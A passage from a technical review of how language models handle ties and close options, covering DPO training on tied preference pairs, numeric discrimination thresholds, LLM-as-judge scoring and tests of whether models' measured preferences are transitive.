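This loss cannot represent a tie. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, give an example from a common dataset, which lists one of two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois as preferred even though GPT-4 scored both at 8.5. Even if μ is already zero, DPO pushes the model towards the listed answer and away from the other. Some developers avoid such pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar answers, and those of Qwen2 kept only the answers that a scoring model scored highest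 and lowest.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that people who must label a tied pair choose each answer half the time. On that assumption, the average DPO loss for the pair is

½ [ −log σ(μ) − log σ(−μ) ]

which is lowest when μ is zero. So fair coin flips teach the model, on average, that the answers are equal. An individual label is still wrong about that, and a small dataset may not contain enough of them for the errors to cancel. The errors won't cancel at all if labellers fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer answer whenever they see no difference in quality. The model then learns the habit.

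The forum post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes how developers could use balanced labels deliberately. It trained Llama 3.2 1B to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant features such as the street number were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose the better hotel in 92% of cases when the correlation held and 64% when it was reversed. Adding 30% near-ties with random labels, chosen so that the hotels differed strongly in irrelevant features, raised accuracy in the reversed case to 87% and left it unchanged when the correlation held. Near-ties that differed little in those features raised accuracy in the reversed case only to 77%. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) develops the idea by choosing the most useful ties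 when there is room for only a few.

Forced labels look more harmful in *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or forced on a tie. Averaged over three benchmarks, its answers scored 58.3% against those of a DPO model trained on the same data, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The score rose to 68.5% when ties with forced labels made up 30% of the data. This doesn't conflict with the hotel experiment, which selected ties to break a known false correlation and tested the model on that correlation, whereas *PLC-DPO* added ties to ordinary data and measured the general quality of answers.

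### A training objective that includes ties

Guo and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with Rao and Kupper's. Their method, TODO, has one loss for pairs with a clear winner and another for ties:

L(clear) = −log σ(μ − α)

L(tie) = −log [ (e^2α − 1) / ( (1 + e^(μ+α)) (1 + e^(−μ+α)) ) ]

The constant α is the threshold that earlier formulas called η. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.5, so two equally good answers tie about a quarter of the time. For a clear pair, y₁ now has to lead by a margin. For a tied pair, the loss is lowest at μ = 0, so training moves μ towards zero unless the model already treats the answers as equal.

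The tie loss has the same minimum as DPO with coin-flip labels, but it uses no wrong labels and has a steeper slope toward that minimum. At μ = 1, its slope is 0.44, compared with an average of 0.23 for coin flips. As α approaches zero, its slope approaches that of training on the pair twice with DPO, once with each answer marked as better.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs of answers. Up to 30% of the pairs were ties, meaning that both answers had the same quality score. The table shows average accuracy on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

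| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO beats DPO in every row, but the table gives little support to the idea that ties carry useful information. TODO's largest advantage, 4.8 points, came with no ties in the data, so it must be due to the margin for clear pairs. Adding ties improved TODO's best average by less than 0.2 points for either model. And DPO's average for Mistral rose by more than 4 points when ties with forced labels made up 10% of the data, whereas harmful noise should have lowered it.

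TODO scored higher than DPO in seven of eight comparisons on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo graded open-ended answers. Mistral's scores fell with both methods as the share of ties grew.

The best evidence for the tie loss comes from human votes. With no ties in the training data, DPO predicted the preferred answer in 77.5% of test pairs and TODO in 76.8%. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, DPO's accuracy fell to 76.3% and TODO's rose to 78.5%. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in translation and summarisation, where labelled ties made plain DPO perform worse, but not versions that used Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula.

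### Labellers who may stay silent

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, attributes ties to the labeller's limited ability to tell answers apart. It finds that even standard datasets contain many pairs whose difference in quality is too small for the labeller to detect. Its method lets labellers declare ties, then sorts them into pairs where both answers are good and pairs where both are bad. A loss that depends only on μ cannot make this distinction, because two excellent answers and two terrible ones can have the same difference in value. The training objectives steer the model towards good answers and limit the unreliable updates that ties can cause.

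With this method, labels from small models produced better results than forced choices by larger models or human experts. The paper concludes that respecting a labeller's limits matters more than using a more capable labeller. But the small models' labels had two advantages over the forced choices, because they avoided guesses and also recorded which ties were good and which were bad. Giving the larger models and human experts the same options would show how much capability still matters.

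Better training results also don't establish why annotators declare ties. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) holds that a tie can express legitimate indifference, which differs from disagreement between annotators who each have a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes repeating about 5% of questions and rewording another 10% to 15% to distinguish such cases from unreliable answers. Annotators also differ in how readily they declare ties, but a single threshold α treats a tie from someone who rarely declares one the same as a tie from someone who constantly does.

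Training on ties may also change what a model's own ties mean. Balanced labels and the tie loss teach a model to treat two answers as equal, even if it can represent every difference between them. If such a model later splits its choices between two similar options, it may have detected the difference but learned to be indifferent to it.

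## Do language models have a limited resolution for value?

If a model ties two options because it cannot detect the difference between them, it should have a discrimination threshold. Duffy and Smith knew which line was longer, so they could measure this threshold in people. The closest equivalent for a language model is a comparison of two numbers, where the experimenter also knows the right answer.

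### Thresholds for numbers

The *Weber fraction* is the discrimination threshold divided by the size of the thing being judged. If someone needs a difference of 10 grams to tell which of two weights of about 100 grams is heavier, their Weber fraction is 0.10. If Weber's law holds, the same person needs a difference of 100 grams when the weights are about a kilogram. For judgments of number, people's Weber fractions usually lie between 0.10 and 0.25.

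Cacioli (2026) estimated Weber fractions for three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. The main test used quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", because models can often compare plain digits perfectly. The larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5% to 200%.

Llama 3 8B had a Weber fraction of 0.20, meaning it needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen 2.5 7B had a Weber fraction of 0.18, with an even wider interval. Mistral 7B's was 0.53, but a Weber fraction describes that model poorly because its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio.

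Even Llama's errors don't look much like those of an agent with limited resolution. If an agent is right 75% of the time when two quantities differ by 20%, and its accuracy follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of their ratio, it should be right about 57% of the time at a 5% difference and almost always when one quantity is three times the other. Llama was right 75% of the time at a 5% difference but only 89% of the time at a threefold one. Cacioli's estimate of the Weber fraction corrects for position bias, and that correction may explain part of the mismatch. But some of the errors probably have other causes, such as misreading one of the expressions.

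Inside all three models, the distance between the representations of two numbers depended mainly on their ratio, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. This logarithmic compression could produce Weber's law. However, Llama and Mistral compressed durations and distances in the same way and were no better than chance at comparing them. Those questions mixed units, so the models may have failed to convert hours to minutes rather than failed to compare magnitudes. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version as a fallback but did not run it. Compression inside a model therefore does not by itself show that the model's choices have a threshold.

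A model's answers can also fail to reflect a difference that its activations encode. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven open-weight models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, but a simple classifier trained on each model's activations identified the larger number in 93% to 99% of cases. Two of the models almost always chose the second number, which an experimenter would record as a tie, although a classifier could distinguish the numbers well from their activations. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

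The classifier shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it when answering. Further training on the task raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so most of the original errors were not due to a fixed limit. GPT-4.1, a larger model, was right 94% of the time without such training, and it erred more often when the numbers were close.

### Why a threshold for numbers is not a threshold for value

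A model that can distinguish $3,001 from $3,000 may still give the extra dollar no weight in its choices, or be unable to judge whether the money is worth more than a car. A threshold for value is the smallest difference in worth that affects the model's choices. It could be much larger or smaller than the smallest difference the model can detect between the numbers in the description.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, came closer to measuring value. They showed AI shopping agents a screenshot of eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. They told the agents to buy a good product for a typical person. The table shows how often the agents failed to pick the better offer. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

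| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rated 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

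Several models missed small discounts more often than large ones, as a threshold or noise would predict. But a single threshold on overall value cannot explain Claude Sonnet 4's results. In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues varied prices, ratings and other features at random and estimated how Claude Sonnet 4 traded them off. An extra 0.1 stars was worth as much to it as a price cut of roughly a quarter. It should therefore have noticed the better rating far more reliably than a 1% discount, but it missed the rating in 29% of trials and the discount in only 0.5%. (The trade-off estimate assumes that every tenth of a star counts equally, so the first tenth may be worth less than this.)

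In explaining their failures, some agents treated all eight products as identical, particularly when the discount was 1%. Others acknowledged the better offer but rejected it, for instance because they preferred the "standard" price, suspected a display error or considered the difference insignificant. Only the first group seems to have missed the difference. These explanations may not be accurate, but they show that a failure rate alone cannot serve as a discrimination threshold.

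### Ties that come from coarse answers

When a language model scores an essay from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each score, and researchers usually keep only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example where this hides a difference between two short stories. The most likely score is 5 for both, so they tie, but the probability-weighted average is 3.84 for one and 3.31 for the other.

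They compared the two methods using four models as judges, on pairs of answers for which people had marked the better one. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the average matched the human choice more often than the most likely score did. Ties explain much of the difference. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied for 17% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B's for 35%. In those pairs, the average was higher for the answer that people preferred about 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. In the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

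In many of these ties, then, the model's probabilities still slightly favored one option. In the remaining errors, the model may have detected no difference, or it may have disagreed with the human judges.

A finer scale did not reduce ties by itself. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose slightly, from 17% to 20%. When they instead used the average score, rounded to the nearest whole number, ties fell from 16% to 3%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first made their scores less spread out and often less accurate. Once a judge has written out one line of argument, its scores may no longer reflect the slight uncertainty that would have separated two close answers.

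Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, also used probabilities to break ties, but their results are harder to interpret because their baseline recorded a tie whenever a judge changed its answer after they swapped the order of the options. In most of the inconsistencies they found, A tied with B and B with C, but A did not tie with C. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, their method reduced the rate of inconsistency from 15.2% to 4.4%.

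A semiorder allows this pattern, so it would not be an error for a judge with a threshold. Breaking ties also removes the pattern whether or not the new winners are right. Accuracy rose too, but *TrustJudge* counts a tie as wrong whenever the correct answer names a winner, so even random tie-breaking could have raised it. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave half credit for ties, so random tie-breaking would not have improved their results on average.

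Coarse scores can also hide a preference that has nothing to do with quality. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), models that judge recorded speech all preferred a clip made 6 decibels louder to the original when they compared the two directly. This preference often disappeared when they scored the clips separately.

### Token probabilities as a finer instrument

When a model must choose between "A" and "B", its scores for the two tokens give a similar measure of slight preference. An experimenter who can read the scores can find a lead of 0.1 points from one reading with the options in each order. Detecting the same lead from sampled answers would take thousands of trials.

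At temperature 0, repeating a question adds no independent information, because the same prompt produces the same scores and the model always picks the highest-scoring option. (Small numerical differences between runs can occasionally change the scores.) A hundred identical answers, like a single answer, show which option scored highest but not by how much.

At temperature 1, repeated answers do show the size of the lead, but only for one wording of the question. Repetition is more informative if the model reasons before answering, because it may write a new argument each time and reach different final scores.

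The instrument can also be too sensitive. Two tokens' scores are almost never exactly equal, and the difference may have nothing to do with value. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether twelve models' choices between investment portfolios met six conditions for treating the scores as utilities, using indices on which 1 is perfect.

| Condition | What it requires | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
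| Completeness | The model answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is more likely to win | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios fit one ranking | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Gradually improving a worse portfolio makes it pass through a tie before it wins | 1.000 for all |
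| Independence | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The perfect results for continuity do not rule out a threshold. The test checks only that the lead changes sign somewhere along the way, so a model with a wide band of near-equal scores in the middle could pass it.

Failures of independence matter more because they show how large a lead must be to be meaningful. Under the index's formula, Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 2.7 points in one portfolio's lead over the other. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.920, which corresponds to only 0.16 points. These conversions are rough because each index is an average over many menus.

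But a point of score represents a different amount of return in each model. Buchanan and Foster estimate that raising a portfolio's expected return from 10% to 11% adds about 1.4 points to its score in Gemma and 0.03 in Llama. The irrelevant third portfolio therefore shifts Gemma's comparison by the equivalent of about 2 percentage points of return and Llama's by about 5, which makes Llama the less stable of the two in terms of return. A lead smaller than these shifts may be real for one set of portfolios, but it is poor evidence that the model values the leading portfolio more in general.

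### When choices and prices disagree

Another way to look for a fine-grained value is to ask the model for a price. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's tastes to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They asked the models for the most this person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

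The two methods should give the same answer. If someone would pay $400 for one flight and $350 for another, and both cost $300, they should become indifferent when the price of the first rises by $50. For 42% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the model, the methods' answers differed by more than sampling noise could explain. In 2% to 13% of pairs, the methods clearly ranked the two offers in opposite orders.

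Ford and colleagues then found the set of values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the average price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Fifteen repetitions of each question had already averaged out much of the random variation. The models were judging for someone else, but the same problem would affect a measurement of their own values. A threshold of 1% measured with one question format would mean little if another format changed the value by 5%.

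A preregistered experiment on gambles found a more systematic conflict in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each of the 28 main pairs of gambles offered a likely small prize or an unlikely large one, such as a 90% chance of $10 or a 30% chance of $30. In separate conversations, the models chose between the gambles and stated a selling price for each. They often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people did in well-known experiments from the 1970s.

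The experimenter calculated how often a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices would imply opposite rankings. The average was 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest. Although an agent that chose and priced at random would score 50%, noise alone does not explain the 48.4%, because most of the conflicts ran in one direction. The models chose the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the reverse in 9.5%. Random answers would produce 25% of each.

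An inability to tell two gambles apart would not by itself bias answers in one direction. The pattern suggests that the gambles come out equal at different points when the model chooses between them than when it prices them, perhaps because choosing draws attention to the chance of winning and pricing to the size of the prize. Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) found something similar in people. Their choices were fairly regular, and so were their valuations, but the two disagreed. Two gambles can therefore be tied in one format and clearly ranked in another.

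The averages for the 28 pairs combine some with almost the same expected value and some in which one gamble was modestly better, so the near-equal pairs need to be examined separately. The models were rarely inconsistent on eight further pairs in which one gamble was better in every respect. But those pairs were clearly unequal and also involved no trade-off between probability and prize, so we can't tell which of these features helped.

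Plotting the rate of reversals against the strength of the models' preferences would help show whether noise causes them. If pricing adds $2 to the value of the riskier gamble, compared with choosing, reversals should be common when the safer gamble leads by less than $2 in choices and rare when it leads by more. If noise caused the reversals, they should be most common near a tie and go in both directions.

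### What a decisive experiment would need

A direct test could repeat GPT-4o's choice between money and a car with a model whose scores are available. The experimenter would keep the car fixed and raise the money from $1,000 to $10,000 in steps of about 2%, which takes 117 sums. At each sum, the experimenter would measure how much higher the model scores the money than the car, with the options in both orders and the question worded in many ways.

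In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) have already used parts of this design. They varied the price of a premium product in ten steps and its quality in five, and recorded the scores of ten models. Doubling the premium product's price relative to the standard one made the models 15 percentage points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely. But the analysis fitted straight lines to the logarithms of price and quality, which would hide a flat stretch near the balance point. The average model also chose the premium product more than twice as often when the purchase was presented as a treat or an upgrade instead of a routine one, so the experimenter has to find the balance point separately in each context before pooling the results.

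*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) does something similar for people, plotting 68,448 choices against their distance from the average valuation. A language model's sampled choices may vary too little for such a plot. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) does not interpret some fitted parameters when fewer than 2% of a model's choices differ from the fitted predictions, because the data then provide little information about those parameters. This is another reason to use scores where possible.

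The explanations for the tie predict different results:

| Explanation | The money's lead as the sum rises | Effect of changing the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on value | Flat near the balance point, then rises | The flat stretch stays in about the same place |
| Noise | Rises steadily | Balance points scatter around one sum |
| Preferential gap | Flat over a range of sums | The flat stretch stays in about the same place |
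| Conflicting orderings | Rises steeply within each wording | Balance points cluster around several sums |
| Coarse answers | Rises steadily, though the recorded answers stay tied | Little effect on the lead |

Chawla and colleagues used four versions of each prompt, but distinguishing a cluster of balance points from a scatter would take many more. The experimenter should also offer the model two sums without the car, to check that it detects each increase. Offering two identical options as well would measure how far the lead moves for reasons unrelated to value.

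An experimenter still could not tell a fixed threshold from a preferential gap without knowing what the options were worth to the model. One way to know this is to train the model to have a particular preference. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen formula for trading off return against risk, and its choices then closely matched the formula.

An experimenter could train a model in this way on clearly unequal portfolios, leaving out close pairs, and then test it on pairs with smaller and smaller differences in value. Describing one portfolio by its average return and risk, and the other as a list of possible outcomes, would stop the model from simply comparing digits. If the model's lead stopped following the formula below some difference in value, across many wordings, that difference would be a threshold for the trained value. The model's untrained preferences, such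 as any about cars, could have a different threshold or none.

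## Are the measured preferences of language models transitive?

If a language model cannot tell close options apart, it may choose x over y, y over z and z over x even though its values are transitive. Researchers have looked for such failures in several ways, with conflicting results. Mazeika and colleagues found almost no cycles in the largest models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on newer models and could predict most choices from a single ranking. But Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found that improving an option often made models less likely to choose it. Chawla and colleagues and Wasson and colleagues found many choices that did not fit a single ranking, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports cycles in the judgments of the models that evaluated the answers.

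| Study | What the models compared | Result | Did it separate close pairs from distant ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Random triples from 500 outcomes | Cycles in under 1% for the largest models | No |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Random pairs from 136 to 168 outcomes | One ranking predicts 94.4% of choices | No |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Seven versions of an outcome with fixed alternatives | 59.5% of curves never decline | Only for neighbouring versions |
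| Chawla and colleagues | 50 items in each of four tasks | Strong stochastic transitivity fails in all seven models | No, but the test allows for sampling error |
| Wasson and colleagues | Violations of seven moral principles | 60% of sets fit one ranking, 22% fit a mixture | No, but a stricter test requires 90% majorities |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Three answers to the same question | Cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of triples | No |

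### Random triples from 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They drew random triples of outcomes and calculated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable.

This is a weak test of close options, because a single toss-up cannot produce a cycle. If a model firmly prefers both x and y to z but picks at random between x and y, either pick gives a consistent ranking of the three. If the model's firm preferences are transitive, a cycle requires at least two toss-ups in the same triple, and even then it occurs only a quarter of the time. A cycle rate of 1% is therefore compatible with two or more toss-ups in up to 4% of triples.

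Two toss-ups rarely fall in the same random triple. Imagine a model that ranks the 500 outcomes, always answers correctly when two of them are more than 40 places apart, and otherwise tosses a coin. It cannot distinguish most outcomes from their 80 nearest neighbours, yet only about 0.9% of random triples would form a cycle. (The result would say more about close options if the triples came mainly from the pairs used to fit the utilities, because the fitting procedure seeks out outcomes with similar utilities.)

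Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities were strongly correlated across seven languages, several phrasings of the question and different option labels. But a correlation over many outcomes depends mostly on the outcomes whose utilities are far apart, so it would stay high even if outcomes with close utilities swapped ranks every time.

Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate ranking for each of seven models in each of four domains: government policies, saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, and saving animals of different species. They then tested each ranking on pairs they had left out of the fit. Accuracy averaged 94.4% across the 28 rankings, and the lowest was 88.9%.

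These pairs were random too, so most were far apart. If a ranking predicted every clear pair correctly and did no better than chance on toss-ups, an error rate of 5.6% would mean that about 11% of the pairs were toss-ups. That is roughly the share expected if a model could not distinguish outcomes within nine places of each other in a ranking of 150. High accuracy is good evidence that a model has an overall ranking, but that ranking could still be fairly coarse.

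### Do the rankings motivate the models?

Zhou and Ackerman mainly tested whether a model would do better work for an outcome it ranked highly. They asked the models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models then compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

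The text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for the higher-ranked outcome.

The judges could detect differences in quality. Texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against texts written without one. Texts won 61.2% of the time when the model was told it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". The models also responded to some promises. When success would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no promised outcome.

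The two outcomes came from opposite ends of each ranking, so near-ties cannot explain why the higher-ranked outcomes had no effect. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce an effect either. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking can predict a model's forced choices without predicting its effort, which is not evidence against transitivity. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that would affect a model's behaviour elsewhere, although they did not test the latest frontier models.

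The models might have had the preferences but not expected their writing to bring about the outcomes. They wrote worse when the outcomes were harmful, which is some evidence against this. However, a model trained to avoid helping with harm could write worse in that case even if it didn't expect its writing to have any effect.

### Small improvements against a fixed alternative

Ajayi and colleagues used a version of the small-improvement test. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ is better than A, the model should also prefer A+ to B. They took outcomes from the list compiled by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. This produced 146 ladders of seven steps. They kept the 100 for which GPT-5.5's judgments reliably matched the intended order.

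MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary of the study, shows a ladder of outcomes in which a person is happy for ten minutes. The ladder runs from "a faint flicker of contentment" to happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before, with the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", in the middle.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. In the main test, they compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order. A curve passed if the share of choices for the ladder option never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, with reasoning on or off, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. In one that failed, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between the person's happiness and saving an alligator, and it became less likely to choose the happiness at two of the six steps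 up the ladder.

A curve fails if it dips even once. If dips were independent, a 1-in-12 chance of a dip at each step would give about the same pass rate.

Chance could easily produce dips between tied options. Suppose two neighbouring steps are equally good to the model, and it has a 50% chance of choosing each one over the alternative. With 20 independent trials per step, the higher step would be chosen less often than the lower one 44% of the time. If all seven steps were tied in this way, fewer than one curve in 500 would pass.

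But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so repeated trials were not independent and could not produce chance dips of this kind. A model that always picks the same position gets 50% at every step, and its flat curve passes the test.

They also report that most choices were decisive, with shares near 0% or 100%. But at temperature 0, even a tiny lead gives a decisive result. If a model is almost tied between a ladder step and the alternative, the exact wording of the step could determine all 20 answers. Suppose a model clearly rejects the bottom two steps of a ladder and clearly accepts the top two, while wording determines the three in the middle, each equally likely to go either way. Four of the eight possible patterns contain a dip, so half of such curves would fail, compared with about 40% in the experiment.

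Wording could matter in the happiness ladder, where the original outcome is one short sentence and the other six steps are much longer. One of the two dips in the alligator example came at the step from "mild, low-key happiness" to the short original. A model with a slight bias towards detailed descriptions would tend to show a dip there.

Ajayi and colleagues concede that models may not be able to tell some neighbouring steps apart, and that a dip would then be a fault of the ladder. This is unlikely to explain most dips. Only six of the 21 pairs of steps in a ladder are neighbours. Even if every error in the direct comparisons involved neighbours, the models would have ranked neighbouring steps correctly about 90% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 with reasoning off would have done so at least 96% of the time, but only 41.3% of its curves passed. Near-ties between a ladder step and the fixed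 alternative could still matter, but the study does not separate curves that come close to such a tie from the rest.

Flat curves also make the pass rate hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend across the steps. Many of the others may have stayed near 0% or 100% because one option was far better than the other. Choices like these are coherent, but they are a weak test of coherence because the better option is easy to pick.

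Turning reasoning on raised the pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54.1% to 74.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning could help by making the answers depend less on wording. But the share of curves with a significant trend also fell by 9 to 12 percentage points in these models, so part of the gain may come from flatter curves. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on.

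GLM-4.5 Base, which had no training after its initial training on text, had the lowest rate, 10.1%. MINT Lab takes this as strong support for the view that such models contain many possible personas. However, Ajayi and colleagues scored this model by its token probabilities instead of by repeated answers, so even a tiny dip could make a curve fail the test. GLM-4.5 Base's curves were about as close to a steady rise or fall as any other model's.

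Ajayi and colleagues argue that simple imprecision would affect every topic equally, whereas models with reasoning off passed 68% of the time on life and species and only 38% on personal freedom. But imprecision causes the most failures when options are close, and some topics may have more close options than others. The comparison also uses only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

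Zhou and Ackerman got a very different result when they checked whether saving more lives increased an outcome's fitted utility. The rank correlation between the number saved and the utility averaged 0.9998 within a single religion, nationality or species. Models can compare numbers more easily than descriptions of happiness, and Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that varied only in number. A fitted utility also combines comparisons with many alternatives, so averaging can hide a dip in preference against one of them.

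### Several rankings or uneven noise?

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four questions, each with 50 items: which of two jokes is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. For every triple of items, they measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and they averaged the shortfalls. They compared this average with the average expected if the probability of choosing one item over another depended only on the gap between the items' overall win rates.

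The shortfall was larger than expected in every model, even when the order and wording of the question stayed the same. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the sacrifice dilemmas. Random splits between close items cannot explain this, because the expected shortfall already includes sampling error. But the analysis does not show whether the violations mostly involved items that were close in value.

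On the explanation that Chawla and colleagues favour, the model has several complete rankings and draws one of them for each answer. They fitted up to five rankings to each model's answers and estimated a weight π for each ranking. The effective number of rankings is

K = exp( −Σ πₖ log πₖ )

which equals 2 for two equally weighted rankings and approaches 1 when a single ranking dominates. On the sacrifice dilemmas, it was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B. Human answers to the same dilemmas gave 2.57. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense.

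The mixture generally predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. However, Chawla and colleagues compared it only with single-ranking models whose noise is equal for all items. They state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But a single ranking can violate it when the noise differs between items, as the earlier example with normal noise showed. Mazeika and colleagues' model allows for this by giving every outcome its own variance, so the violations are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' account of a single, noisy ranking.

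The results on city populations show how uncertainty about one item could cause violations. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its fitted rankings, which had a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Triples that included Denver violated the strong form of transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%.

Suppose every other city has a fixed place and only Denver moves, appearing near the top in 40% of answers and near the bottom in the other 60%. The tenth city always beats the thirtieth, and the thirtieth beats Denver 60% of the time. The strong form of transitivity then requires the tenth city to beat Denver every time, but it also wins only 60% of the time. These choices would fit either a mixture of rankings or a single ranking with an unreliable estimate for Denver. Chawla and colleagues attribute such cases to persistent confusion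 about particular items, and use competing values to explain only the moral and aesthetic questions.

The mixture also doesn't explain some violations. For half-lives, the fit gave each of OLMo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B only one ranking, but all three still violated the strong form more than expected, typically by 7.7, 4.1 and 3.1 points respectively.

Counting cycles in majority choices would help to decide between the two accounts. Independent normal noise cannot produce such a cycle, however uneven it is, whereas a mixture can. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But 50 items form 19,600 triples, so one example is weak evidence. A count restricted to triples with majorities of at least 60% in every pair would be more useful, because it would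 exclude the closest ties. (The threshold has to stay below two-thirds, because a mixture cannot produce a cycle in which every majority is larger than that.)

The ladder experiment raises another problem for the mixture account. If a model draws its rankings at random from the same mix for every pair, the triangle inequality limits how far its choices can dip:

P(A over B) − P(A+ over B) ≤ P(A over A+)

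The dip cannot be larger than the share of direct comparisons in which the model ranks A above A+. If the model ranks A+ above A in 95% of those comparisons, the dip can be at most 5 percentage points. A drop from nearly 100% to nearly 0% would need another explanation, such as a ranking that changes with the wording or with the alternative on offer.

### Seven moral principles

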